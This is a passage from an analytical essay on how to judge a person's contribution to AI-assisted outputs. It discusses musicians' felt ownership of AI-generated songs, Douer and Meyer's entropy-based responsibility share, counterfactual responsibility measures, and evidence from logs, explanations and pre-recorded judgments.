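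All ten did much the same task with the same two tools, so differences in their contributions probably do not explain such different answers. They seem to disagree partly about what kind of thing an AI system is and partly about what "own" means, since a claim to payment is different from a feeling that something is mine. The engineer's claim to full ownership is therefore not evidence that the engineer contributed more than the songwriter who split ownership three ways.

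### Effort and rewriting

A songwriter and drummer in the Rhapsody Refiner trial admitted that one change to their song would not have happened without the software. They still felt that the song was more theirs, because the software had only given them an idea and they had "put it in all the work". Both the drummer and the software were necessary to the result, as the drummer recognised, but the drummer's feeling of ownership came from the work they had put in. They did not want the tool to produce more finished variations, because a song made by adding a perfect output would feel less like their own.

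Krol and colleagues conclude that AI systems meant to support artistic ownership should require effort from their users. This may be good advice for designers, but if the feeling of ownership follows effort, it is weaker evidence that users influenced the music. A designer could make a tool more laborious, and users would feel more ownership without having any more influence. In a related finding that psychologists call the IKEA effect, people value things more highly when they have put work into making them, as when they assemble a bookcase from someone else's design.

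Tong's survey, the largest of the music studies, also concerns effort. It covered 355 students in an elective composition course. None were music majors, 48% had no musical training, and 77% had never composed. They generated music from text prompts and then had to edit it. At the end of the course, students who found the AI more supportive also reported more ownership. Tong's statistical model connects the two indirectly. Support is associated with confidence in one's own creativity, confidence with absorption in the task, absorption with engagement in the work, and engagement with ownership.

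The survey supports the idea that people who work harder on AI-generated music feel more ownership of it. However, Tong measured engagement by asking students about it in the same questionnaire as ownership, so a student who loved the course might have rated everything highly. Tong ran two statistical checks for this kind of bias and found no serious problem, but they cannot show how much any student really edited. As Tong acknowledges, a survey at a single point in time also cannot show whether engagement caused ownership or the reverse. Students may have worked harder on music that already felt like theirs. And because the course required everyone to edit, the survey does not show how students would feel about a track they had accepted unchanged.

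Effort may matter less when no machine is involved. The two musicians interviewed by Polimetla and colleagues chose songs they had written themselves as their high-ownership projects, and neither thought effort was important. One, a sound producer, said the work often seemed to flow out of them, and the other, a singer and ukulele player, didn't mind that a project had been easier.

### Choosing among outputs

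When software can produce a complete song in half a minute, much of the human work is choosing. In *Exploring the Collaborative Co-Creation Process with AI*, Fu, Newman and colleagues (2025) studied a ten-week university course in which teams of students with little or no music production experience each made and released three songs. Nine of the 20 students gave interviews, most in the summer after the course. One team used the song generator Suno about 50 times and picked the best melody. Students saw such choices as a reason to consider the work under their control. One said that it was "mainly us who wrote the prompts and chose" whether to use the results.

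Choosing is a real contribution if the person can tell the options apart and would have rejected a bad one. A composer in the Rhapsody Refiner trial said they needed discernment to pick out ideas and shape them into a piece, and a trained composer plausibly has it. The students knew less. One recalled that every idea seemed good at first, and admitted that the team's limited knowledge sometimes led them to "just go with what [AI] gave us". Another stopped listening after hearing a beat they liked on the fifth attempt. That student did choose the beat, but someone with no particular taste in beats might also have stopped there.

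The student who stopped at the fifth beat estimated that AI had supplied "70 or 80 %" of a whole song, and said that if AI does the work for them, "It's not mine". One team avoided a powerful music generator because they worried that it would come close to making its own song. So at least some beginners notice when AI is doing most of the work, and feel less ownership because of it.

Fu and colleagues nonetheless warn that success with AI may lead beginners to overrate themselves. Many of the students praised the finished songs as their own achievements even where AI had played a decisive part. The researchers suggest that this pride may be partly an illusion, because the students had skipped most of the usual preparation and might not know enough to judge the results. This is an interpretation, since the study did not measure how much each student contributed. The students also worked in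 teams of four to six, so one who calls a song "ours" may be crediting a teammate who spent four to five hours correcting the chords.

### Whether a piece "sounds like me"

*Negotiated Creative Agency in AI-Assisted Music Production* is based on interviews with 30 independent musicians. They distinguished music that "sounded good" from music that "sounded like me", and technical quality alone did not persuade them that they were the music's authors. They mostly used AI to get past creative blocks, test genres and make quick drafts. To get useful results, they had to prompt repeatedly and select, edit and recombine the output. The study describes four ways of working: tool-assisted creation, human-led co-creation, hybrid authorship and AI-dominant production. Musicians kept reassessing their part in the work, sometimes giving up control and later taking it back, so the same person might answer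 a question about ownership differently at different stages of a song.

If a musician edits a draft until it sounds like them, the resemblance is some evidence of their work. But software could produce the same resemblance by imitation. A professional composer at the second co-design workshop wanted to train the tool on their own ideas. That tool's first draft could sound like the composer before they had made any decisions about the piece.

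A musician can also contribute a great deal to music that doesn't sound like them. A professional producer in the two-week trial wrote in her journal that the best part was finding chord colours she "wouldn't identify with" her own style. She thought the tool's main benefit was that it forced her to give up some control and make room for something new. She also spent the first hour of one session refining ideas it had already given her. If we judged her contribution by whether the chords sounded like her, we would miss that work.

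### Other musicians and older tools

People can also feel little ownership of their own work when no AI is involved. The sound producer felt less ownership of projects that brought no credit or royalties. The singer and ukulele player's low-ownership project was another person's song, for which they recorded some ukulele. The playing was entirely theirs, but the song was already in production when they joined, and nobody told them when it came out. They felt a "creative attachment" to it but no ownership. If musicians are asked only about a whole song, their low ownership of it can obscure the fact that they made one part entirely themselves.

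Samplers and drum machines would make a better comparison with AI than other musicians do because, like AI, they supply sounds that the user did not perform. A producer who builds a track around a recorded drum break chooses, cuts and arranges it, much as the students did with AI output. But neither study by Krol and colleagues compared AI with these older tools, nor did Fu and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, or Tong, so their results don't show whether AI has a special effect on the feeling of ownership or whether musicians respond the same way to any tool that supplies ready-made material.

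### How far the feeling shows contribution

Most of these studies are small, and many participants were people the researchers already knew or could easily reach. Musicians who volunteer to spend weeks with an AI tool may also be unusually interested in AI, or unusually keen to defend their part in the work. The more serious problem is that the researchers often had an independent record of what participants did but did not compare it with what the participants said about ownership.

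| Study | Participants | Evidence about ownership | Other records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krol and colleagues, co-design study | 13 musicians from a university music faculty and the researchers' networks | Discussions and journals | Video of composing sessions, with no comparison |
| Krol and colleagues, Rhapsody Refiner trial | 8 musicians from the laboratory's networks | Interviews | Usage logs, with no comparison |
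| Fu and colleagues | 9 of 20 students on a course | Interviews | Weekly process logs and finished songs, used as background and to prompt memories |
| Wang and colleagues | 10 songwriters, partly a convenience sample | Ratings and interviews | Logs of the controls each person used, with no comparison to ownership ratings |
| *Negotiated Creative Agency* | 30 independent musicians | Interviews | None |
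| Tong | 355 students on a course | One questionnaire | AI-generated and edited versions of each track, not analysed |

Tong's course came closest to providing the missing comparison, because every student handed in both the raw AI track and the edited version. A researcher could measure how much each student changed the track and see whether those who changed more felt more ownership. This measure would miss some contributions, such as a good prompt or a sensible decision to leave a passage alone, but it wouldn't depend on the students' opinions of themselves.

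Under the test that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took from Nozick, a feeling of ownership is good evidence of contribution only if people who contributed little generally don't have it. But these studies include few such people. Rhapsody Refiner does nothing until a musician supplies a phrase, Tong's students had to edit, and the ten songwriters brought songs they had already written. To find out how often people claim music they barely influenced, researchers would need to include people who typed one prompt and kept the first result.

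Musicians say they would feel less ownership if the software did more. The drummer said this about more finished variations, and the student said it about work that AI does for them. Both were predicting their own feelings, which people don't always do accurately. The electronic producer said they would feel bad about passing off AI work as their own. That may be true, but most musicians would want an interviewer to believe it about them.

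The lyrics study allows a limited comparison because the same people used two tools. On average, they rated their control over how the lyrics would adapt 4.9 out of 7 with MultiVerse and 3.9 with the prompt, and their understanding of how their instructions affected the system 5.0 and 4.0. Their ratings for "mine" were almost the same for both tools. None of the differences between the tools was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with ten people, so this does not prove that ownership is independent of control. But with MultiVerse, the songwriters rated both their control and their understanding well above their ownership. Judging their control and understanding by their feeling of ownership would probably have underestimated both.

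When a musician sincerely says "this is mine", it is somewhat more likely that they supplied material, rewrote something or made choices that mattered. The claim is poor evidence of how much they contributed, especially when we compare different people, because people disagree about what ownership means and how much credit a machine can deserve. It is probably better evidence when one musician compares several of their own songs. Polimetla and colleagues found that average ratings on all nine questions, including those on control and effort, were higher for the project that felt more like the participant's own. But participants had sorted their projects into high and low ownership before they answered, which could have influenced the ratings.

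The reasons musicians give for feeling ownership are more useful than the feeling itself, because other people can often check them. Someone could compare the pianist's claim to have written the original motif with the file they uploaded, and the student's hours on the chords should have left traces in the saved versions of the song. The electronic producer's 10% is harder to check, because it could refer to notes, ideas, hours or emotional effect.

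## Measuring a person's share in many AI-assisted decisions

It is hard to know what the electronic producer meant by assigning 10% of a song to the software. When a manager decides hundreds of cases with an AI system, the record is easier to measure because we can compare each recommendation with the choice that followed. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, developed a formula that turns such a record into a number from 0 to 1. This number, the responsibility share, is the proportion of the variation in a person's choices that the system's recommendations do not explain.

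Douer and Meyer intend the share to measure causal responsibility, a person's actual influence on outcomes, which can differ from the duties of their role. They also suggest using it to measure meaningful human control, on the premise that such control requires the person to have some causal responsibility. But the tracing condition does not require every operator to have causal responsibility. The analyst who tested Herbert's hiring software could satisfy the condition without deciding on any applicant, so a low share for Herbert would not show that nobody satisfied it. The share might still help us check whether someone who says "this is my decision" usually makes any difference to the outcome.

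### Entropy and the responsibility share

The formula uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the highest possible for something with two outcomes. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0, because we already know how it will land. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time falls in between, at about 0.47 bits. In general, if p(x) is the probability of each outcome x, the entropy is

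H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Let X be a manager's choice to accept or reject an applicant, and let Y be the system's recommendation. H(X) is our uncertainty about her choice when we know nothing about the case. H(X|Y), the conditional entropy, is the average uncertainty that remains once we know what the system recommended. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, defined the share as the ratio of the two:

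responsibility share = H(X|Y) / H(X).

If the manager always follows the system, knowing the recommendation removes all our uncertainty about her choice, so her share is 0. If her choices have no statistical connection with the recommendations, her share is 1.

To calculate H(X|Y) from a record of decisions, we take the joint entropy of choices and recommendations, H(X,Y), and subtract the entropy of the recommendations, H(Y). The 2018 paper has the correct formula, but an online copy of Douer and Meyer's next paper on the model misprints it, subtracting H(X) instead of H(Y).

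Suppose the system recommends accepting half of the applicants and rejecting the rest, and the manager overrides both kinds of recommendation equally often. She then also accepts half, so H(X) is 1 bit and her share equals H(X|Y). If she follows the system in 80% of cases, her share is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.72. The same calculation gives 0.29 if she follows it in 95% of cases and 0.08 if she follows it in 99%.

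| Cases in which she follows the system | Responsibility share |
|---|---|
| 80% | 72% |
| 95% | 29% |
| 99% | 8% |

A manager's share is therefore much higher than the proportion of recommendations she overrides. If she overrides one recommendation in five, her share is 72%, because we are still quite unsure what she will do even after we see the recommendation.

The pattern of overrides also matters. If the manager overrides 10% of recommendations, spread evenly over both kinds, her share is 47%. Now suppose she rejects everyone the system rejects, plus a fifth of those it would accept. She still overrides 10% of all recommendations, but her share is only 37%, because we can predict her choice perfectly whenever the system recommends rejection. (The misprinted formula would give 40%.)

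Some extreme cases have surprising results. A manager who always does the opposite of what the system recommends has a share of 0, because we can predict all her choices from the recommendations. If she accepts everybody, both entropies are 0 and the share is undefined.

In the general version of the model, the system may also gather information, analyse it and carry out the action. The person's share is then the uncertainty that remains about the final action, given everything the system measured, inferred and chose. This calculation reduces to the simple ratio when the person always has the last word. The person at the button in Horowitz and Scharre's example, who fires whenever the light goes on, has a share of 0. Douer and Meyer point out that, if we ignore time pressure, an operator who must approve each action can have the same share as one who can only veto it. In their model, the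 share depends on the information operators have and how they use it, and both kinds of operator may have the same information.

### Predicted and measured shares

The 2018 paper also predicts what share a perfectly rational person would have. Such a person relies on the better source of information, so the share falls as the system gets better at telling cases apart and rises as the person does. In Douer and Meyer's calculations, the share falls below 20% when the system is more than twice as good as the person at telling cases apart, and is close to 0 when it is three times as good. These figures assume that the person and the system's designers agree about how bad each kind of mistake is.

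In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested these predictions on 60 students who played quality-control inspectors in a factory. In each trial, a student saw a rectangle representing an item and decided whether to accept or reject it. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped, so the students could not be certain. A red or green light showed how an automated system had classified the item. Students gained a point for a correct decision, lost a point for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

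Half of the students had a hard version of the task, in which someone who made the best possible use of the rectangles, without a system's help, would have been right about 69% of the time. The other half had an easier version, where this figure was about 87%. Every student worked with two systems, one that was right 69% of the time and one that was right 87% of the time. They made 100 decisions with each system. The first 50 were mainly practice, because the model applies to people whose abilities and habits are stable.

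| Student's accuracy | System's accuracy | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% |
| High | High | 47% | 60% |

The measured shares rose and fell as the model predicted, but in the second row, where students with the hard task used the better system, their share was almost four times what it should have been. Douer and Meyer attribute this to the students overestimating their own ability and giving the system too little weight. The additional influence made their decisions worse. They distinguished defective from intact items less well than the system did by itself, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the light.

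A high share therefore does not show that a person improved the decisions. If an organisation set its staff a target share to prove that they were not rubber-stamping, it might get more overrides and worse results.

### How much the students thought they contributed

After using each system, the students rated six statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). Douer and Meyer calculated subjective responsibility from three of them. The first was "I used the indications from the classification system to select an action", and the second was that the student had relied more on the system than on their own abilities. They reversed the scores for these two, so that less reliance counted as more responsibility. The third was that the system had contributed little and the student "could have similar performance without it".

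Subjective responsibility followed the measured share closely. Students with the hard task averaged 4.3 with the less accurate system and 2.5 with the more accurate one. Those with the easier task averaged 4.9 and 3.9. The four averages were in the same order as the measured shares, and across the six groups in this experiment and a second one, the correlation was 0.94. Because this correlation is between group averages, it does not show how accurately any individual student judged their own contribution.

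The three statements are about reliance on the system, not about whether the decisions felt like the student's own or whether anyone could blame the student for them. The experiment therefore shows that groups of people can judge roughly how much they used a red or green light, but not that their feelings of ownership would have been as accurate. The conditions were also unusually favourable. The students learned after every trial whether they had been right, and Douer and Meyer had told them to compare what the two systems contributed. A musician working with a song generator gets no such feedback, and Herbert never found out how the applicants he rejected would have performed.

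A further statement, that with this system "a human remains responsible for the classification process", did use the word "responsible". Students agreed with it more strongly than with the statements about their own contribution. For the more accurate system, those with the hard task gave it 4.3 on average but rated their own contribution at only 2.5. Douer and Meyer treat the answers as ratings of another person's responsibility and conclude that students judged others much as they judged themselves. But they compared the two sets of ratings only after normalising them, which removes the difference in level. The students may have thought that a human can be responsible for decisions that a machine mostly made.

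Douer and Meyer also used a statistical model to examine what linked the experimental conditions to subjective responsibility. The most important factor was how good students thought the system was. Their measured share and their opinion of their own ability had smaller roles. Since Douer and Meyer did not vary these opinions separately, the analysis cannot prove that the opinions caused the responsibility ratings. If they did, someone who wrongly believes that a system is poor could sincerely overstate their own contribution to its output.

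### A system that raises too many alarms

Douer and Meyer's second experiment tested a less obvious prediction, that people should rely less on a system whose alarm threshold is very different from the one they would choose, even if it is much better than they are at telling cases apart. All 30 students did the hard task with two systems that were equally good at distinguishing defective from intact items. One was the accurate system from the first experiment. The other showed a red light at the slightest sign of a defect. It missed almost no defective items but also flagged 65% of the intact ones, so a red light was little better than a coin toss as a sign of a defect.

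The model predicted shares of 12% with the balanced system and 73% with the over-cautious one. The measured shares were 43% and 85%. The students relied too little on the balanced system, to about the same extent as in the first experiment. They rated the over-cautious system's ability at 3.6 out of 7 and the balanced system's at 5.9. They rated their own responsibility at 4.2 with the over-cautious system and 2.3 with the balanced one.

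The students' ratings and measured shares were both higher with the over-cautious system, so they were right that they had contributed more. Douer and Meyer also report that, after normalisation, average subjective responsibility was identical to the average measured share. This adds very little because there were only two systems. Some common methods of normalising, such as setting the lower average to 0 and the higher to 1, make any two pairs of averages identical if both are higher for the same system.

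### Random overrides and careful agreement

The experiments support the model's predictions about behaviour, but they do not show that the share measures a person's judgment. A manager who overrides one recommendation in five, chosen by a random number generator, without opening the files has a share of 72%. If she ignores the system and tosses a coin for every applicant, her share is 100%.

These results are correct in one sense, because the system did not determine her choices, and someone who decides by coin toss still has to answer for the result. But causal contribution is the difference a person's own judgment made or would have made, and this manager exercised no judgment about the applicants.

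Careful reviewers can have very low shares. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, ten of which are wrong, and a reviewer reads every file and corrects exactly those ten. If the recommendations and the errors are evenly balanced, her share is 8%. A colleague who overrides ten recommendations at random will probably miss all ten errors and add about ten more, but his share is also 8% because the formula does not take into account whether a decision was right.

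The measure also cannot distinguish the reviewer from someone who would never notice an error, if the system makes none while both are working. Both would agree with every recommendation and have a share of 0. They differ in what they would have done if the system had been wrong, which an organisation could find out by planting known errors among the recommendations.

The share can also be low when the system has no influence at all, as with a manager who never sees its recommendations. Suppose half of the applicants are suitable, she and the system each judge 95% of them correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on about 90% of applicants, because both are usually right, and her share will be about 45%. If they each judged 99% correctly, her share would be about 14%. She would still decide every case herself, and her share would be lower only because she and the system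 were both more accurate.

Douer and Meyer could reply that the share measures a person's *unique* contribution. If the system would have reached the same decisions without the manager, it is fair to say that she added little to the outcomes. That is useful to a company deciding whether to keep her in the process, but it does not help us judge whether she exercised her own judgment. Nor does it help us judge whether she understood the system well enough to satisfy the tracing condition, since a person can have a share of any size without knowing what the system is likely to get wrong.

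The formula also has practical limits. It requires enough decisions to estimate how often each combination of recommendation and choice occurs, and it assumes these frequencies are stable. If a reviewer checks carefully in the morning and approves everything in the afternoon, her average share does not accurately describe either period. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), which applies the model to a real operator's job as a proof of concept, adds that researchers often cannot conduct systematic surveys because too few people in an organisation hold the same role.

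### Scoring a single past decision

April's complaint concerns one rejection, and an average over Herbert's decisions does not show how he made that one. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) accept that the share does not apply to single events, because the probabilities the formula requires cannot be determined from a single choice. Their paper opens with the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion in 2011 through unauthorised trading after failing to act on a warning from its own systems. The bank's chief executive resigned, and Douer and Meyer ask whether people should always have to resign when they ignore a warning that turns out to be right.

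They propose two scores for such events. The first measures how much of the information behind a decision came from the person. It compares three estimates of the probability that something is wrong: one based only on the system's output, one based only on the person's observations, and one that combines both in the ideal way. The score is higher when the combined estimate is closer to the one based on the person's observations. The second score measures how reasonable the action was by comparing its expected value with that of the best available action.

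In Douer and Meyer's worked example, 20% of cases are real problems. The system raises an alarm, which by itself would put the probability of a problem at 72%. The person has seen strong evidence that nothing is wrong, which by itself would put it at 1%. Combined, the alarm and the person's evidence put it at 8%. The person ignores the alarm, and the problem turns out to be real. Douer and Meyer calculate that 79% of the information for the decision came from the person, and that ignoring the alarm was fully reasonable even though it was a mistake.

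This protects people from blame based only on hindsight, but both scores describe what an ideal reasoner would have done with the evidence. Someone who had the same evidence and ignored the alarm because they wanted to go home would get the same scores. The reasonableness score also depends on the scale we use to value outcomes. An action worth one point less than the best one scores 0.37, but if we multiply all the values by ten, the same action scores almost 0.

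Herbert would probably score well on reasonableness, because the system was an accredited product. The score for information would be harder to calculate because it requires the system's error rates, and the accreditation may well have misled Herbert about how often the system wrongly rejected Black women.

### Asking what would have changed the outcome

Computer scientists have also developed ways to measure causal responsibility for a single outcome. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern start from the ordinary idea that something is a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. They then find the smallest number of other changes, N, that would make the outcome depend on a particular person's action. The person's degree of responsibility is 1/(N+1).

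For example, if a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter has a degree of responsibility of 1, because any one of them could have changed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one vote became decisive, so each supporter's degree is 1/6. These degrees do not have to add up to 1.

Chockler and Halpern's measure gives Herbert a degree of responsibility of 1 for April's rejection, because she would have gone through if he had chosen differently. The careful reviewer also gets 1 for every decision she makes, as does the person who fires when the light goes on, because the measure gives the maximum to anyone whose choice determines the outcome. The responsibility share for always following a system is 0. Neither number is much help in determining whether a person exercised independent judgment.

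Their method is more useful if we apply it to the recommendation. Suppose the system correctly recommends accepting a good applicant. If it had recommended rejection, a reviewer who relies on her own reading of the file would still have accepted the applicant, but a manager who follows the system blindly would not, so the outcome depends on the recommendation only in the manager's case. The share doesn't capture this difference. To detect it, we need to know how each person would have responded to a different recommendation, and we may not be able to learn that from a record of past choices.

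Douer and Meyer criticise this kind of model for being deterministic and covering only a known set of actions and their outcome. It cannot help a designer estimate how much influence a person will have on average over many uncertain cases. That objection is fair for designers, but the focus on a known outcome is an advantage for someone judging a case like April's.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, and their definition of blame is closer to the tracing condition. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and none of them knows which. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. But each has a degree of blame of 1/10, because blame is the responsibility a person should expect to have, given what they know. Chockler and Halpern add that in legal arguments, what people should have known may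 matter more than what they actually knew. Herbert's blame for the discrimination would then depend on how likely he should have thought it was that the software was biased. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definitions leave out people's intentions and the other options they had, both of which matter for moral responsibility.

A more recent method compares a joint system with a person working alone. In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) simulated the diagnosis of pneumonia from chest X-rays. An AI system decided the cases it was confident about and flagged the rest for a doctor, who was simulated by a stronger AI model. The researchers called an error avoidable if the doctor working alone would have got the case right, and inevitable otherwise. They found 73 avoidable errors and 85 inevitable ones, only two of which the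 system had flagged.

Qi and colleagues hold the doctor responsible for those two errors alone. They assign the other 156 to the AI system and whoever designed the flagging mechanism, including 83 that the doctor would also have made. They admit that this may seem counterintuitive, since flagging those 83 cases would have changed nothing, but they justify it by the standards a responsible AI system should meet. Their figures therefore combine a causal comparison with a moral rule about who should have asked for help. The rule is still useful for tracing because it directs attention to the designers when the doctor never saw the case.

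### Measuring contribution to generated text

The simple version of the responsibility share requires a choice between accepting and rejecting, so it does not apply to a song or an essay. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a related measure for text. The measure uses a language model to calculate how surprising a text is with and without the person's prompt. If the prompt removes 60% of the surprise, the human contribution is 60%. The formula is I(x;y)/I(y), where I(y) is the total surprise in the output and I(x;y) is the part that the person's input explains.

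Xie and colleagues measure a person's share by how much the person's input explains, whereas Douer and Meyer measure it by how much the machine's output leaves unexplained.

Xie and colleagues generated news articles, poems and abstracts from different amounts of human material. The measured human contribution was highest when the model only polished a person's finished text, lower when it worked from a summary, and lower still when it had only a title. The measure matched human judges' assessments on 96% of 1,500 pairs of texts. This is weaker evidence for the measure than the figure suggests, because the judges were instructed to define human contribution as the proportion of information that came from the person, which is the definition behind the measure. Xie and colleagues had also left out pairs whose scores were very close.

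They warn that contributing information is not the same as creativity or authorship, and that selecting and editing can be important creative work. A measure of this kind depends only on how well the prompt predicts the output, so it would not count the choice made by the students who ran a song generator about 50 times and kept the best melody. The score also falls if someone makes the model's output more random, even though the person's input is unchanged.

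Random material can inflate this score, much as random overrides inflate the responsibility share. In *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, Amin, Lu and Yin (2026) asked models to write news articles from a title and to include eight meaningless codes, such as "PX-7A9-A11". Each code is almost impossible to predict without the prompt but almost certain with it, so it adds a lot to the measured human contribution. In a test with one model, articles written from a title and eight codes scored higher than articles written from a summary of the key ideas.

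The result also depends on how much of the prompt the evaluator sees. With another model, the same articles averaged 85% human when the evaluator had the full prompt and 15% when the codes were missing from it. A company that stores whole prompts and a teacher who sees only what the student typed could reach opposite conclusions about the same essay.

Amin and colleagues also point out that no formula can reliably measure a student's contribution from the prompt and essay alone. Suppose a detailed prompt accounts for most of an essay. The student may have written that prompt or copied it from an earlier conversation with an AI system. The text is the same in both cases, so any method that uses only the text must produce the same estimate. If the student's true contribution is 80% in the first case and 0 in the second, the estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 40%, which is wrong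 by 40 percentage points either way. A more accurate estimate requires evidence of how the student produced the text, such as drafts, revision histories or authenticated logs.

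## Establishing a person's contribution to a single output

A complaint or a dispute about authorship usually concerns one output, and a person's average share over many decisions does not show how that output came about. We need evidence of the output's history and a clear idea of what to look for in it. Someone can type dozens of prompts without influencing anything important, or settle the most important question with one word.

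### When a person's reasons shape the work

Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, applies meaningful human control to work made with generative AI. Cao argues that authorship depends on whether the person's judgment and reasons shaped how the work developed, not on how many steps they carried out, who had the first idea or who made the final selection. Someone who leaves all the drawing or playing to AI can still be the author if they decide the theme, the structure and the standard the result must meet. A person who rejects many outputs may still only be reacting to what the system produces. In Cao's example, a user asks for a cat in boots and gets a picture that matches the request, but everything else about it may come from the system's default style.

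The tracking condition already requires a system to respond to human reasons. Cao's complaint is that people tend to apply it as if those reasons were complete before the work began, when creators often find out what they want along the way. Cao therefore proposes "dynamic-reflexive tracking", which has four conditions:

- the person's reasons can form and change during the work, in response to what the AI produces;
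- the person takes up these changes reflectively, by evaluating them and accepting, rejecting or revising them;
- the reasons alter later choices and the direction of the work;
- the person can reject the system's default direction and start one that it did not offer.

Suppose a songwriter is using a music generator for a song about her father's death. She plans a full band, but one version has no drums in the chorus, and she realises the bareness suits the words. From then on she rejects every version with drums in the chorus and strips down the verses to match. The idea came from the software, but on Cao's account the chorus is hers, because she adopted a reason for it and that reason governed her later choices. If she had kept the drumless version without thinking about it, the chorus would reflect almost none of her judgment.

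These conditions revise tracking and leave tracing largely undeveloped, as Cao admits. Cao requires only, as a "minimal tracing requirement", that an identifiable person understands the AI's role, abilities and limits well enough for the task and can answer for the key choices. Cao justifies this on the grounds that finding the responsible person is not the main difficulty in creative work. But the songwriter could meet all four conditions without knowing that her generator sometimes reproduces existing melodies, or that others might blame her if it did. Evidence that her reasons shaped the chorus would establish her contribution, but not whether the tracing condition is met.

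### Explaining the choice afterwards

A person's own explanation is the easiest evidence to get. Cao offers creators fourteen questions to ask themselves, adapted from those investors ask startup founders. They include why am I keeping this melody rather than another one, what did the AI produce that changed my mind and why, what would I reject even if it were technically fluent, and would another person who typed a similar prompt get almost the same work? These questions are better than "is it yours?" because many of the answers refer to events that someone else can look for.

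People can invent explanations, and a creator who likes a result may claim to have intended it all along. Cao therefore counts a reason only if it affected choices made during the work. If the songwriter says that the bare chorus was essential, but she accepted drums whenever the generator supplied them, her reason probably didn't affect her choices. Cao also warns against treating the questions as a strict test of authorship. An articulate person may explain decisions they never controlled, and a person with real control may struggle to describe it.

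Explanations can also mislead when nobody is making anything up. Michele Loi, in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, argues that scholars who explore an argument with AI and later rewrite all the prose tend to remember the AI's part as scaffolding they have since removed. They may also compare themselves with someone who accepts whatever the AI writes, when they should compare themselves with someone who used no AI. Loi expects scholars to resolve most doubts by reporting less AI use, because admitting to it can damage their reputation. Someone facing blame has the opposite incentive, so when April complains, Herbert would do better to stress how much he relied on the software.

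### Logs of prompts, edits and rejections

A log made at the time does not depend on what people later remember or wish to say. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, built a writing program that shows each AI suggestion in grey until the writer accepts or ignores it. Accepted text turns black, like the writer's own. The page then no longer shows which words came from the AI, so the program has to save that information when the writer accepts them.

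In their online study of 176 people, participants who received suggestions in their own style felt more ownership of the text than those who received ordinary suggestions, by about 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. However, they also took about five percentage points more of their text from the AI. Judging contribution by felt ownership would therefore have wrongly suggested that they wrote more of the text themselves than the other group did.

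The most informative log entries are often the rejections, because the finished work doesn't show them. If the log shows that the songwriter discarded eleven versions with drums after first hearing one without them, that supports her claim that she was acting on a reason. The order of events also matters, because a reason she first mentioned after the last edit cannot have guided her edits.

A log records a person's actions, but the same action can follow from careful thought or from none. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports on 960 notes that software drafted from doctors' conversations with patients. The doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. A doctor who left a note unchanged may have read it closely and found it correct, or may have signed it without reading it. Heavy editing is also ambiguous, because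 the doctors' individual averages ranged from under 2% of the words to 69%, and these differences could reflect their taste in prose as much as their care.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) similarly argues that, in organisations, a recorded human review may be little evidence that anyone could have detected or stopped a harm. Investigators also need to know whether the reviewer had enough expertise, time, information and authority to disagree. A log also omits anything that happened away from the screen, such as a conversation with a bandmate that settled the song's structure.

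### Judgments recorded before the AI's answer

If people write down their own answer before they see the AI's, we can compare it with their final answer to see what the AI changed. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate 12 teaching videos on ten aspects of quality, from 1 to 5. They first rated everything by themselves, then saw an AI system's scores and reasons and could revise their own scores.

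Where the AI's score was correct or nearly so, the experts revised only 17% of their ratings. They kept the other 83% as first given, so we can attribute those ratings to the experts even where the AI agreed. A record of overrides lacks this evidence. A careful reviewer who always agrees with an accurate system has no overrides, but she could use her earlier notes to show that she had reached the same answers herself.

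Judgments recorded before a person sees the AI's comments also show when a correct answer did not originate with that person. In a video about meiosis, a form of cell division, the narrator put DNA copying in the wrong phase. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but the AI system caught the mistake. An expert who lowered her rating after reading the AI's comment might sincerely endorse the new score, but she reached it with the AI's help.

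The method can be unreliable when people know that the AI's answer is coming, because they may write down only a guess. Their first judgment may also depend on software already. If software drew up the shortlist or summarised the files, it has influenced Herbert's opinion of an applicant before he sees any recommendation. The method can also be unfair to people doing creative work. The songwriter's plan called for a full band, so a comparison of plan and result would credit the software with the bare chorus and overlook what she did with it. For such work, it would be better to record a reason at each turning point, before asking for the next version. A note reading "no drums in the chorus from now on" would be good evidence of her contribution if her later choices fit it.

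### Replaying a decision with different reasons

Cao's reply to the problem of invented reasons depends on whether the work would have developed differently if the person's reasons had been different. Cao gives no procedure for finding this out, but with generative AI we can sometimes test it. We restore the project to the point of decision, change the instruction that expressed the reason, and run the system again. Suppose the songwriter had asked for "a bare chorus". If we delete those words and 18 of 20 new versions have drums, the instruction made a difference. If hardly any have drums, the chorus would probably have been bare without it.

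Several runs are necessary because the output varies, sometimes even under settings meant to prevent it. Dong and colleagues fixed the version of their AI model, set its randomness to zero and used the same starting number for any remaining randomness. The system's average error was still 0.55 points in one run of all the videos and 0.60 in another. By the time of a real dispute, the developer may also have withdrawn the model.

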